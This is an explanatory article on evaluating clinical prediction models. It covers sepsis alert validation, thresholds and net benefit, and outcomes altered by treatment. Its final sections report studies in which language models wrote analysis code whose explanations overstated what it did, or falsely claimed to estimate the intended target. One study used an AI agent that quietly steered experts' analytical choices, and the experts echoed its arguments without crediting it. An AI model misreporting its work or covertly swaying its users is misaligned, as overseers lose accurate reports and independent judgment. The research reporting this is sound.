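Nobody can observe when a doctor first thinks of sepsis, so evaluators use a recognition proxy, a recorded event that stands in for that moment. Their choice of proxy can change whether an alert counts as early or late. The invented patient's alert came 75 minutes before the doctor's written note, but 10 minutes after the antibiotic order, 30 minutes after the lactate order and 50 minutes after the nurse's extra checks.

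Each proxy has a weakness. A note is closest to the doctor's thinking, but doctors often write it later. Test orders have clear times, but some hospitals order lactate by protocol, without any particular suspicion about the patient. Using those orders would date recognition too early and make a model look worse than it is. Treatment usually comes after suspicion. Diagnostic codes are easy to extract but can lag by days.

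The choice of proxy made a large difference in Kamran and colleagues' data. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.61 before the first fluids order, 0.53 before the first blood culture and 0.47 before the first order of any kind. The fluids figure is highest mainly because that cut-off removes so little data. Fewer than a third of the sepsis patients had a fluids order, and the typical order came four minutes after the patient met the criteria. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the proxy before the analysis and then repeating the test with plausible alternatives.

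### Two questions before deployment

Yang and colleagues want hospitals to find out, before deploying a model, whether the information its performance depends on will be available when staff most need help, and whether anyone has adequately tested the model where that information is missing or different. A good result at another hospital may not answer either question, because doctors there may order the same tests at the same point in care.

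Another of their constructed examples shows why the second question matters. A model's only input is whether a doctor has acted. One group of doctors is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and the model trains on equal numbers of patients from each. It learns to predict a 75% risk when a doctor acts and 25% otherwise. It is right 90% of the time with the better doctors and 60% with the others. Its average squared error in the weaker group is 0.2625, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every patient a risk of 50%. The model would therefore perform worst at a hospital that bought it to make up for weak diagnosis.

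Some developers make the stronger claim that their model recognises a change in the patient before clinicians do. According to the paper, testing that claim requires an independent judgment of when the change became recognisable. Reviewers might read a patient's record as it stood at 6:00 on the third day after pancreatic surgery, without knowing what happened next, and decide whether the recovery had gone off course. The model's alert would have to come after the change was recognisable and before the recognition proxy. The evaluation would also have to check the model's accuracy and false alarms against the reviewers' judgments.

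This standard is demanding and takes a lot of expert time. It also doesn't fully remove clinicians' influence, since the reviewers may rely on measurements that a clinician took because they were worried about the patient. The paper is a proposal with no patient data, so it can't show how many existing models would pass.

### When nobody orders the test

A model that depends on test orders could be worse than no model. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, describe an "awareness deadlock", in which a doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and so orders no lactate test. The model gives a low score because there is no lactate result, and the doctor takes the low score as a reason to wait.

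Their example is a sepsis model by Delahanty and colleagues, which had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97 and replaced missing values with −9,999. A model can learn to associate this number with patients who don't have sepsis. In the emergency department data that Prasad and colleagues used for training, 51% of patients without sepsis had no lactate result, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. In these data, a missing lactate result would look like an excellent sign that a patient doesn't have sepsis. The deadlock is a theoretical risk, and the paper doesn't document a case.

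The researchers built a model from nine facts available for nearly every patient on arrival, such as age, temperature and blood pressure. Its AUROC was 0.77 on held-out patients. A second model added three yes-or-no questions and whether the patient had a major long-term illness, and reached 0.83. Researchers answered the questions from patients' charts, so a busy triage nurse's answers might be less reliable.

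These scores are well below Delahanty's, though the patients differed and the sample included extra people who looked septic, which made the task harder. A model that works before anyone suspects sepsis will probably be somewhat less accurate. The researchers suggest using the simpler model to prompt staff to consider a lactate test.

### What these inputs are good for

Some models can still usefully include clinicians' judgment. For a hospital manager deciding how many nurses to schedule, it doesn't matter whether a prediction comes from blood pressure or from a doctor's orders. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend models based on charges for this kind of planning. They also suggest comparing such a model with one that reads scans. If the doctor's actions imply a low risk of a blood clot in the lung but the scan model predicts a high one, someone should look at the scan again.

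The best evidence for using clinicians' judgment as an input comes from CONCERN, a warning score openly based on how nurses document their patients, including how often they check on them. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units either to show staff the score or to continue with usual care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. After adjustment, patients in units with the score had a 35.6% lower risk of dying in hospital. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Unplanned ICU transfers rose by about 25%, which may have helped staff save lives.

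The trial compared the score with usual care, so it didn't test whether a score based on vital signs alone would have done as well. But it does show that a model can help even if someone at the bedside already knows what it reports. A nurse may be worried for hours before a doctor hears about it, and the score puts that worry on the whole team's screens. The researchers say that CONCERN can predict deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other warning systems, but those systems are also software, so the figure doesn't mean that the score detects deterioration before nurses do.

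A hospital could therefore fairly claim that CONCERN spreads nurses' concerns faster, but not that it catches what nurses miss. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expertise. If a hospital used the score to justify cutting nurses' time with patients, it would cut off the information the score depends on.

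## Excluded patients, scoring units and alert thresholds

The AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model come from a February 2026 study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, 7,401 of them with sepsis. Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients, and version 2 performed better at every site and threshold.

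A hospital deciding whether to use version 2 also needs to know how many cases it will catch and how many alerts will be wrong. The study's data support very different answers, depending on which patients the analysis includes, whether it counts hospital stays or individual scores, and what alert threshold it uses.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis encounters removed by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
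| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first antibiotic, lactate or culture order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that catches 60% of the remaining cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per score, for sepsis within four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Michigan and Oregon are large academic centres. Emory's data came from six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth is a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. The model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department.

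### Septic before the first blood count

Epic advises against using version 2's scores from a patient's first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because those scores varied too much in Epic's own tests. The researchers followed this advice, so patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving, and before a blood count was available, had no usable score and were excluded from the study.

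The rule is reasonable for testing early warning. It would be unfair to judge a model on scores that nobody is supposed to act on, and there is little time to warn anyone about a patient who is septic almost on arrival. But the rule excludes some of the fastest-developing cases, and which ones it excludes depends partly on how quickly the laboratory returns results. Suppose two patients at different hospitals both meet the criteria 50 minutes after arrival. If the first hospital has the blood count back in 40 minutes and the second takes 70, the first patient stays in the study and the second is excluded.

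At Michigan, the rule removed 30.1% of sepsis encounters and left 1,345, so there were about 1,920 to begin with. Catching 60% of the 1,345 means catching about 807, or 42% of the original number. The 60% figure describes only patients for whom the model can give a usable score. A hospital director who wants to know what share of all sepsis patients will trigger an alert in time should use the 42%. Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that they needed no alert, but the study doesn't report how quickly they were treated.

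Other tests of version 2 also leave patients out. Dutta and colleagues dropped 8,995 encounters that lasted less than an hour. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 study at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, dropped 119 hospitalizations in which the first score came at the moment sepsis began. These were about a tenth of its sepsis cases.

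Developers could fill in the missing results and score everyone, but this also changes who gets an alert, because replacing a missing result with a typical value can hide what its absence indicated about clinicians' judgment. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026) cites an intensive care model that used only information about which measurements were missing and predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.68.

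### One stay or one score

Version 2 calculates a new score every 15 minutes. An evaluator can treat the whole stay as one prediction and check whether the score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began, or treat each score as a separate prediction and check whether sepsis followed within a set period, such as four hours.

Suppose ten patients cross the threshold and two of them develop sepsis, so the PPV per stay is 20%. Each of the ten spends 20 hours above the threshold, which produces 80 high scores per patient and 800 in total. Only each septic patient's 16 scores in the four hours before onset count as correct, so 32 of the 800 scores are correct and the PPV per score is 4%.

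Both figures are correct. A hospital that puts each flagged patient on a watch list once can use the 20% to estimate what share of them will develop sepsis. A doctor who sees a high score at 15:00 can use the 4% to judge how likely the patient is to be septic by 19:00.

The number of false alarms per true alert is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, the share of wrong alerts divided by the share of correct ones. Per stay, Michigan's PPV of 13% gives 6.7 false alarms per true alert, and Oregon's 26% gives 2.8. Per score over four hours, 2% gives 49 and 4% gives 24. Those last two percentages are heavily rounded, and the study's more exact counts give a range of 23 to 68. Few hospitals would show staff every high score, so 68 is a better measure of how poorly one score predicts the next four hours than of how often staff would be interrupted.

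The Tufts study applied both methods to the same 31,951 hospitalizations, using an alert threshold of 25 and a version of the model not tuned to local patients. Staff did not see the scores.

| Unit | AUROC | PPV | False alarms per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Prediction (sepsis within eight hours) | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

The researchers argue that the usual patient-level method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, they had used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignores any false alarm earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they had used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The method could instead understate performance at a hospital with many long stays, because a patient who spends two weeks there without sepsis has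 more than a thousand chances to trigger a false alarm.

The fall from 0.86 to 0.62 is unusually large. At the four systems, the AUROC per score was 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight. Local tuning probably explains some of the difference. The Tufts researchers also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital equally long. Most sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours, when scores also tended to be high. Pooling all the hours therefore raises a model's AUROC for ranking new arrivals above patients on their third day, which doesn't help in choosing between two new arrivals.

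Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When the Tufts researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Suppose an alert goes off at 2:00 and sepsis begins at 11:00. The alert is nine hours early, so it counts as false, and the mute then hides every further warning until 10:00. This is dangerous if the nurse dismissed the first alert, but a nurse who kept watching the patient has lost nothing. The AUROC is the same in both cases. In the four-system validation, the same kind of mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were still false. Its researchers recommend muting.

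### What a threshold implies

To compare the four systems fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis stays. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Each site had tuned the model on its own patients, so the same score can mean different things in different hospitals. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation, according to the Tufts researchers. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis stays at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems.

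The scores are also not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A hospital therefore has to find out what risk its chosen score corresponds to before judging whether the threshold makes sense.

The rule for setting a threshold from benefits and burdens also works in reverse. If a hospital starts to alert at a risk of t, its choice implies how it weighs the burden of a false alarm (C) against the benefit of a true alert (B):

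C ÷ B = t ÷ (1 − t)

A hospital that alerts at a predicted risk of 5% is acting as though one true alert is worth 19 false alarms, though it may never have discussed that tradeoff. At 20%, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 1/4, so one true alert is worth four false alarms.

The PPV can't be used as t here because it averages over everyone the model flags, including patients with very high scores, while t is the risk of a patient who only just qualifies. At Michigan, the average flagged stay had a 13% chance of sepsis, so a patient who just reached a score of 14 presumably had a lower one. A hospital that chooses 14 as its threshold accepts more than seven false alarms for each extra case it catches at that score.

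Many teams let a statistical formula pick the threshold. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) show what can go wrong in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, using the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancer. They put the risk of death or severe illness at 95% if a cancer goes undetected and 15% if doctors find it, so detection lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. Unneeded surgery carries a 5% risk of serious complications. The threshold should then be 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

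The threshold that minimised the total number of errors in their data was 31%. Minimising errors treats a missed cancer and an unneeded operation as equally bad. Among 1,000 women like those in the study, of whom 410 would have cancer, raising the threshold from 6% to 31% would spare about 140 women an unneeded operation and miss about 41 more cancers. By the researchers' estimates, missing one cancer is as bad as doing 16 unneeded operations.

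Another popular formula picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert). This implicitly sets the burden ratio equal to the odds of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues used a statistical rule of this kind and found a best threshold of 9 for all encounters, but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Sepsis affected 2.9% of all encounters and 10% of those admissions. Under this formula, a true alert would be worth 33 false alarms in the full group but only nine among the admitted patients, although the nurse's work and the benefit to the patient are the same in both groups.

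### Net benefit

Once a hospital has chosen t, it can use the ratio to put true alerts and false alarms on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this to working out a profit when income and costs are in different currencies. For n patients:

net benefit = (true alerts ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

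A result of 0.016 means the alerts are worth as much as finding 16 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The alerts are compared with checking nobody, which scores zero, and with checking everybody.

At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 stays in the study involved sepsis. At a threshold of 14, version 2 would catch about 25 of them and wrongly flag about 163 other stays. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 stays for hospitals that weigh false alarms differently.

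| Chosen t | False alarms worth one true alert | Follow the alerts | Check everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| 5% | 19 | 16.0 | −9.5 |
| 20% | 4 | −16.2 | −198.8 |

These alerts are the best of the three options only if t is between about 2% and 13%. Below that range, checking everybody is better, and above it the false alarms outweigh the cases found. A hospital could change the score that triggers an alert to suit its own t, so the table evaluates one setting rather than the model. But the setting also catches 60% of cases at Oregon, where the net benefit at a t of 20% is positive, at about 10 per 1,000.

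Vickers and colleagues also show why a good AUROC is not enough. If a developer divided every predicted risk by ten, the ranking of patients and the AUROC would stay the same. But a man with a 40% risk of serious prostate cancer would be told 4%, and might well decline a biopsy he needs. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 was fairly poorly calibrated and gave a net benefit only at low values of t, where false alarms carry little weight.

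B, the difference that earlier treatment makes, is the hardest number to find. It is close to zero if the doctor was about to prescribe antibiotics anyway. At the four systems, the median true alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, but the study did not measure whether patients did better. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* describes a different alert in British hospitals, where flagged patients had a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths and were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. If 10% of septic patients die and a true alert cuts that by 14%, it takes about 71 true alerts to save one life. At Michigan's ratio, those would come with roughly 480 false alarms. Whether the benefit justifies that many false alarms depends on what each one involves, since a course of unneeded antibiotics is a much greater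 burden than two minutes of a nurse's time.

### Who does the extra work

Net benefit combines gains and burdens that fall on different people. Nurses and doctors make the extra checks. Patients without sepsis may get drugs and blood tests they don't need, while a septic patient whose score never rises above 13 gets no alert. Other patients on the ward may wait longer while staff respond to false alarms.

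That waiting matters most when a hospital is short of staff. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers show how to calculate the net benefit a hospital can achieve with limited resources. In the simplest case, if Michigan's staff could assess only half of the flagged patients and picked them at random, the net benefit at a t of 5% would fall from 16 per 1,000 to 8.

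*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the alert threshold should depend on capacity. In its example, 10% of people ask for a service unprompted and 60% ask if an algorithm flags them. With 40 places for 100 people, the best policy is to flag the top 60, which fills every place. With ten places, the best policy is to flag only the top 30, because places go at random to those who ask and a longer list would let people with less need take some of them. The gain can be small. With ten places, flagging 30 people instead of 40 raises the average need of those served from 0.70 to 0.71 on a scale of 0 to 1.

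The effect was larger in their simulation, which used sepsis alert data from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. A model with an AUROC of 0.806 also outperformed one with 0.826 by up to 22.8%, because a hospital uses only part of the range of thresholds that an AUROC covers. These are the simulation's most favourable results, and they assume random allocation, which is pessimistic for a ward where a nurse can see the highest-scoring patient first. The researchers report that their rule still works well when staff give some priority to high scores.

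A hospital can also change who receives the alerts. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues in which the Epic Deterioration Index alerted the rapid response team automatically. The team was called out more often, and fewer inpatients died, although the study shows an association and something else may have lowered the death rate. The extra work went to the rapid response team, whose job is to assess deteriorating patients, rather than to the ward nurse.

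## Outcomes changed by treatment, and language models that write the analysis

Suppose a model warns that a ward patient may have a cardiac arrest, the rapid response team treats the patient, and the arrest never happens. The record now shows alarming vital signs followed by a good outcome. If developers train the next version of the model on many such records, it will learn that patients like this are fairly safe. This is decision dependency, the effect of past treatment decisions on the outcomes in the data. It also happens without alerts, because doctors already give extra care to the patients they worry about.

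### The asthma rule

A well-known example is a mid-1990s project that tested machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

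Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. The rule that these patients were at lower risk described the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural network, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but nobody could read the network to see what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, the network might have rated them as low risk too. Logistic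 regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but as a single number that people could see and change.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, and the researchers suspect the same cause. They suggest that experts remove or redraw such terms, which depends on someone noticing them. Any doctor would question the asthma rule, but doctors could easily miss a distortion that matched what they expected. Removing the asthma term also only stops the model from using asthma directly, and doesn't give the right risk for asthma patients.

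*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* gives another account of the case, in which the doctors also suggested that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and get to hospital sooner. If so, some of their lower risk was already present when they arrived and was not a result of intensive care.

### Recorded risk and risk without treatment

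To separate the two kinds of risk, let X be the facts recorded about a patient, T whether the patient received the treatment (1 for yes, 0 for no) and Y the recorded outcome. An ordinary model estimates E[Y|X], the average recorded outcome among patients with the same X. Y(0) is the outcome a patient would have had without the treatment, so E[Y(0)|X] is the risk without treatment. Nobody can observe Y(0) for patients who were treated.

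The table gives an invented example with 1,000 pneumonia patients in each group.

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care | Recorded risk | Risk without intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 900 patients, 45 die (5%) | 100 patients, 20 die (20%) | 6.5% | 20% |
| No asthma | 100 patients, 6 die (6%) | 900 patients, 99 die (11%) | 10.5% | 11% |

By recorded risk, the asthma patients look safer. Without intensive care, they would be almost twice as likely to die as the others.

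A standard test on held-back records would score the wrong ranking higher. In this example, a model that ranks patients without asthma first has an AUROC of 0.56. One that ranks asthma patients first, as a doctor deciding on admission should, has an AUROC of 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The test counts the 45 deaths that happened in intensive care but not the deaths that intensive care prevented.

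The size of the error follows from a simple formula:

E[Y(0)|X] − E[Y|X] = share treated × average reduction in risk among those treated

For asthma patients that is 0.9 × 15 percentage points, or 13.5. For the others it is 0.1 × 5, or 0.5.

The last column of the table uses the death rate among patients who received ordinary care, which is justified only under two assumptions. One is conditional ignorability, which means that among patients with the same recorded facts, whether they got the treatment was unrelated to how they would have fared without it. This would fail if doctors kept some asthma patients out of intensive care because they looked well in a way the record doesn't capture. The 100 untreated patients would then be healthier than the other 900, and the true risk under ordinary care would be above 20%.

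The other assumption is overlap, which means that some patients with each set of facts went untreated. If all 1,000 asthma patients had gone to intensive care, the data would contain no death rate for untreated asthma patients. A model trained on untreated patients might still estimate one by extrapolating from people without asthma. Developers can check overlap by counting the untreated patients with each set of facts, but they have to ask the clinicians how they chose whom to treat, because ignorability can't be checked from the same data.

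If both assumptions and some more technical ones hold, E[Y(0)|X] equals E[Y|X, T=0], and developers can estimate it by training only on untreated patients. They can also train on everyone with treatment as an input and set treatment to "no" for every prediction. A third method gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Here, each of the 100 untreated asthma patients would count ten times, to represent all 1,000.

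Recorded risk is still the right target for some purposes, such as forecasting next year's deaths under the same treatment policy. Risk without treatment isn't enough to show who would benefit, since a patient can be in great danger and gain nothing from intensive care. For this reason, the British liver score compares predicted survival with and without a transplant.

### Eleven language models and seven prompts

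A developer may now leave these choices to a large language model, a program that writes text and code from a written request. Researchers have proposed a system in which a clinician asks for a prediction model in plain words and a language model guides the clinician through building it. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models correct for decision dependency when they write such an analysis.

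They used three settings. In child welfare, the task was to predict which children would be referred to a hotline again within six months, and the past decision was whether to investigate the first call. In employment, the task was to predict earnings, and the decision was enrolment in job training. In healthcare, the task was to predict a patient's costs, and the decision was enrolment in a care management programme. The healthcare records came from the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. In all three, the intended target was the outcome without the intervention.

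Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each model answered each of seven prompts 30 times per dataset, for a total of 9,240 responses, counting two versions of the child welfare data separately. Every prompt described the task, explained the columns, showed ten rows of data and asked for Python code. Another language model graded the responses. Its grades on the main question, whether the code used a valid method for the intended target, matched those of one of the researchers on 104 of 105 sample responses from the newer models.

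The table shows how often the healthcare code passed.

| What the prompt added | First six models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2% |
| How enrolment may affect costs, and how staff will use the predictions | 57% | 99% |
| The same, with a brief mention of the target | 67% | 99% |
| The same, with a fuller definition of the target | 72% | 99% |
| The target in mathematical notation, and the ignorability assumption | 96% | 100% |
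| An instruction to train only on patients who were not enrolled | 100% | 100% |
| The notation, the assumption and the instruction | 100% | 100% |

Without guidance, none of the 180 responses from the first set passed, and only three of the 150 from the newer set did. The 57% in the second row is an average over models with very different results. GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 passed all 30 times, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed twice and GPT-5 nano never passed.

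The jump to 99% is encouraging, but the plain description was a strong hint. The child welfare version stated that investigating a case might protect the child and so change the outcome. It added that the code could use the past decision in training, but that the final model should not take it as an input. An analyst who knows to write that has already noticed decision dependency, so the unguided prompt is a better test of what happens when the analyst hasn't.

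Even without guidance, the newer models did better in the other settings, passing 23% of the time in child welfare and 78% in employment. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment data were easier because many researchers have used them to study the effects of treatment, and the language models may have read that work. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all 30 times in employment, 24 times in child welfare and once in healthcare. A developer therefore can't assume a model that handles the problem in one setting will handle it in another.

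### Good explanations with the wrong code

In 60 of the 150 unguided healthcare responses from the newer models (40%), the explanation described the problem but the code did not address it. A reviewer who read only the explanation might well assume that the code did.

In 25 of the 60 healthcare responses, the explanation stated that the code did not estimate costs without enrolment. That is a fair answer to a request that never specified a target. GPT-6 Astra mentioned the problem in 28 of its 30 unguided child welfare responses but corrected for it in none. In the example that Zhang and Coston print, it described its predictions as risk under past screening practice. An analyst who understood that description could ask for different code. The other 35 healthcare responses are more dangerous because they had no such warning.

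False claims to have estimated the intended target were rarer. Zhang and Coston found them in 1.1% of the newer models' unguided responses. Among the first six models, the rate rose from 3.8% without guidance to 8.1% with the plain descriptions. These descriptions led to correct code in many responses, but other responses wrongly described a model trained on everyone's recorded outcomes as predicting the outcome without intervention.

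Models can also write correct code without stating the assumptions behind it. When the prompt told the newer models to train on patients who were not enrolled, all 150 healthcare responses did so, but only 17 named an assumption the method requires. If the programme's doctors had enrolled patients for reasons missing from the data, the predictions would be wrong, and most of the responses would not have warned the analyst.

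### How much the error would change predictions

Zhang and Coston never ran the generated code, so their study does not measure how far off the predictions were. In healthcare, the error was probably small, because only about 0.9% of the records were for enrolled patients. If enrolment cut a patient's yearly costs by $5,000, the formula above implies that the average prediction would be too low by 0.009 × $5,000, or $45. Patients in Obermeyer's original study cost more than $7,000 a year on average, so that error would be less than 1% of the average cost.

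The error would be larger for the sickest patients, since programmes enrol from the top of the list. If every enrolled patient were in the top 3%, about 30% of that group would be enrolled, and the group's predicted costs would be about $1,500 too low per patient. That might change the order of some patients near the cutoff, but it is small compared with the roughly $35,000 a year that patients in the top 5% cost in the original study. The assumed saving of $5,000 per enrolled patient may also be too high, because the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues reviewed suggests care management does not lower costs overall.

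The low enrolment may also help explain why the language models did so badly in healthcare. Ten rows drawn at random from these data would contain no enrolled patient about 90% of the time. An enrolment column of all zeros gives little reason to worry about enrolment, although the correct response would still be to ask or to state the assumption.

In child welfare, the same mistake would matter much more. Zhang and Coston modelled their synthetic records on real data in which agencies investigated about half of the calls. About 25% of the children were referred again, compared with an estimated 30% if agencies had investigated none of the calls. Predictions from the recorded outcomes would therefore be about five percentage points too low on average. Zhang and Coston doubled the effect of investigations in their synthetic records, which makes the error about ten points.

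Many clinical problems are closer to child welfare than to the care management data. Doctors give antibiotics to most patients in whom they recognise sepsis, so recorded deaths are a poor guide to what would happen without treatment. Training only on untreated patients may not help, because few recognised cases go untreated, and those few probably differ from the rest. For example, a patient in palliative care may have declined antibiotics. Developers might do better to predict the outcome under usual care and to state that they are doing so.

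Correcting for enrolment also leaves the choice of outcome unchanged. Zhang and Coston kept cost as the outcome and acknowledge that it is an imperfect proxy for health need, so a response could pass their test and still rank patients by spending. The newer models named the original authors or related sources in 26% of their healthcare responses, so some of the models may have recognised the data. But recognising it wouldn't necessarily lead a model to correct for enrolment, because the lesson of the original research is about spending.

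### Experts who follow their agent

A human analyst is supposed to catch these mistakes. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested how independently experts make such choices when working with an AI agent, a language model that can write and run code by itself. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes the agent.

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of decisions, analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate whether an advice programme had made farms more productive, then recommend whether to expand it or stop it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical choices they faced along the way:

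- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- compare changes over time between farms in and out of the programme, or compare their levels after statistical adjustment
- estimate the effect for all member farms, or only for enrolled farms
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to those that produce more

Each choice was between two defensible options. A separate coin flip decided which one the agent would favour each time, and the participants didn't know this. The agent's hidden instructions told it to argue honestly, not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

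Zhang and Coston report that participants chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its preference had no effect. For the choice of outcome measure, the figure was 92%. Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The analytical choices mattered for the final advice. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, and that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop the programme, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The direct effect of the agent's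 preference about what to recommend was much smaller, at 17 points, and could have been chance. The agent may therefore have influenced the advice mainly through the earlier technical choices.

When both options are defensible, experts who take a reasonable suggestion save time and aren't making an error. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, states that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. But the second figure represents only six of 11 analysts, and those 11 had chosen not to use the agent, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

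The trial also differs from clinical work in ways that could matter. The participants had no stake in farming, while a sepsis specialist might hold firmer views about who counts as a case. But the agent in the trial argued for its options, so participants at least knew there was a choice. In many of Zhang and Coston's unguided responses, the language model simply wrote code that predicted the recorded outcome, so an analyst may never learn that there was another target to consider.

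### What a reviewer can still check

Hospitals often rely on a person to approve an analysis before anyone uses it. The trial suggests that the analyst's written reasons are weak evidence of independent judgment, because a reviewer can't tell which ones came from the agent. When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their choices accurately, so they weren't confused about what they had done.

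Adding a second analyst may not help much if both use the same agent. Suppose each analyst follows their agent's choice of outcome measure 92% of the time, and the two otherwise choose independently. They will agree 85% of the time if their agents favour the same option, but only 15% of the time if the agents favour opposite options. Their agreement would mostly reflect the agents' shared preference. The same could happen across hospitals, and IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a false consensus if many teams use one model.

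Expertise seems to help in some ways. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did a data science assessment with an agent. Those who delegated more to the agent got further, but their solutions were more often invalid. The experts tended to break the task into parts and examine the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. A hospital that judges analysts by how quickly they deliver a model would discourage such checking. Checking for errors is also different from questioning a defensible choice, and in Anthropic's trial, according to IT之家, more experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

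Analysts could write down the target before opening the agent. Zhang and Coston recommend that the request specify the outcome, the past decision, the facts available before that decision, the patients to train on and the assumptions that make them suitable. According to IT之家, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for the user's view first or present the best case for both options. Neither team has shown that its advice works in practice, though full instructions produced valid code almost every time in Zhang and Coston's experiment.

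A reviewer should then read the code, not just the explanation. Zhang and Coston's checks include which column the code predicts, which patients it trains on, how it weights them and how it uses the past decision to make predictions. Asking the language model whether its code is sound is less reliable. When Zhang and Coston asked the first six models how confident they were that their code had avoided the problem, the answer depended on the format of the question. In 331 of 1,260 cases, the model replied "not applicable" when asked for a percentage but gave a confidence level when offered categories.

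For the pneumonia data, these checks would quickly show whether a model's training data included patients from intensive care. But the code can't show why doctors had sent some asthma patients there and not others, so the reviewer would have to ask the doctors.

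## Edited cases, rubrics and prompts in tests of medical language models

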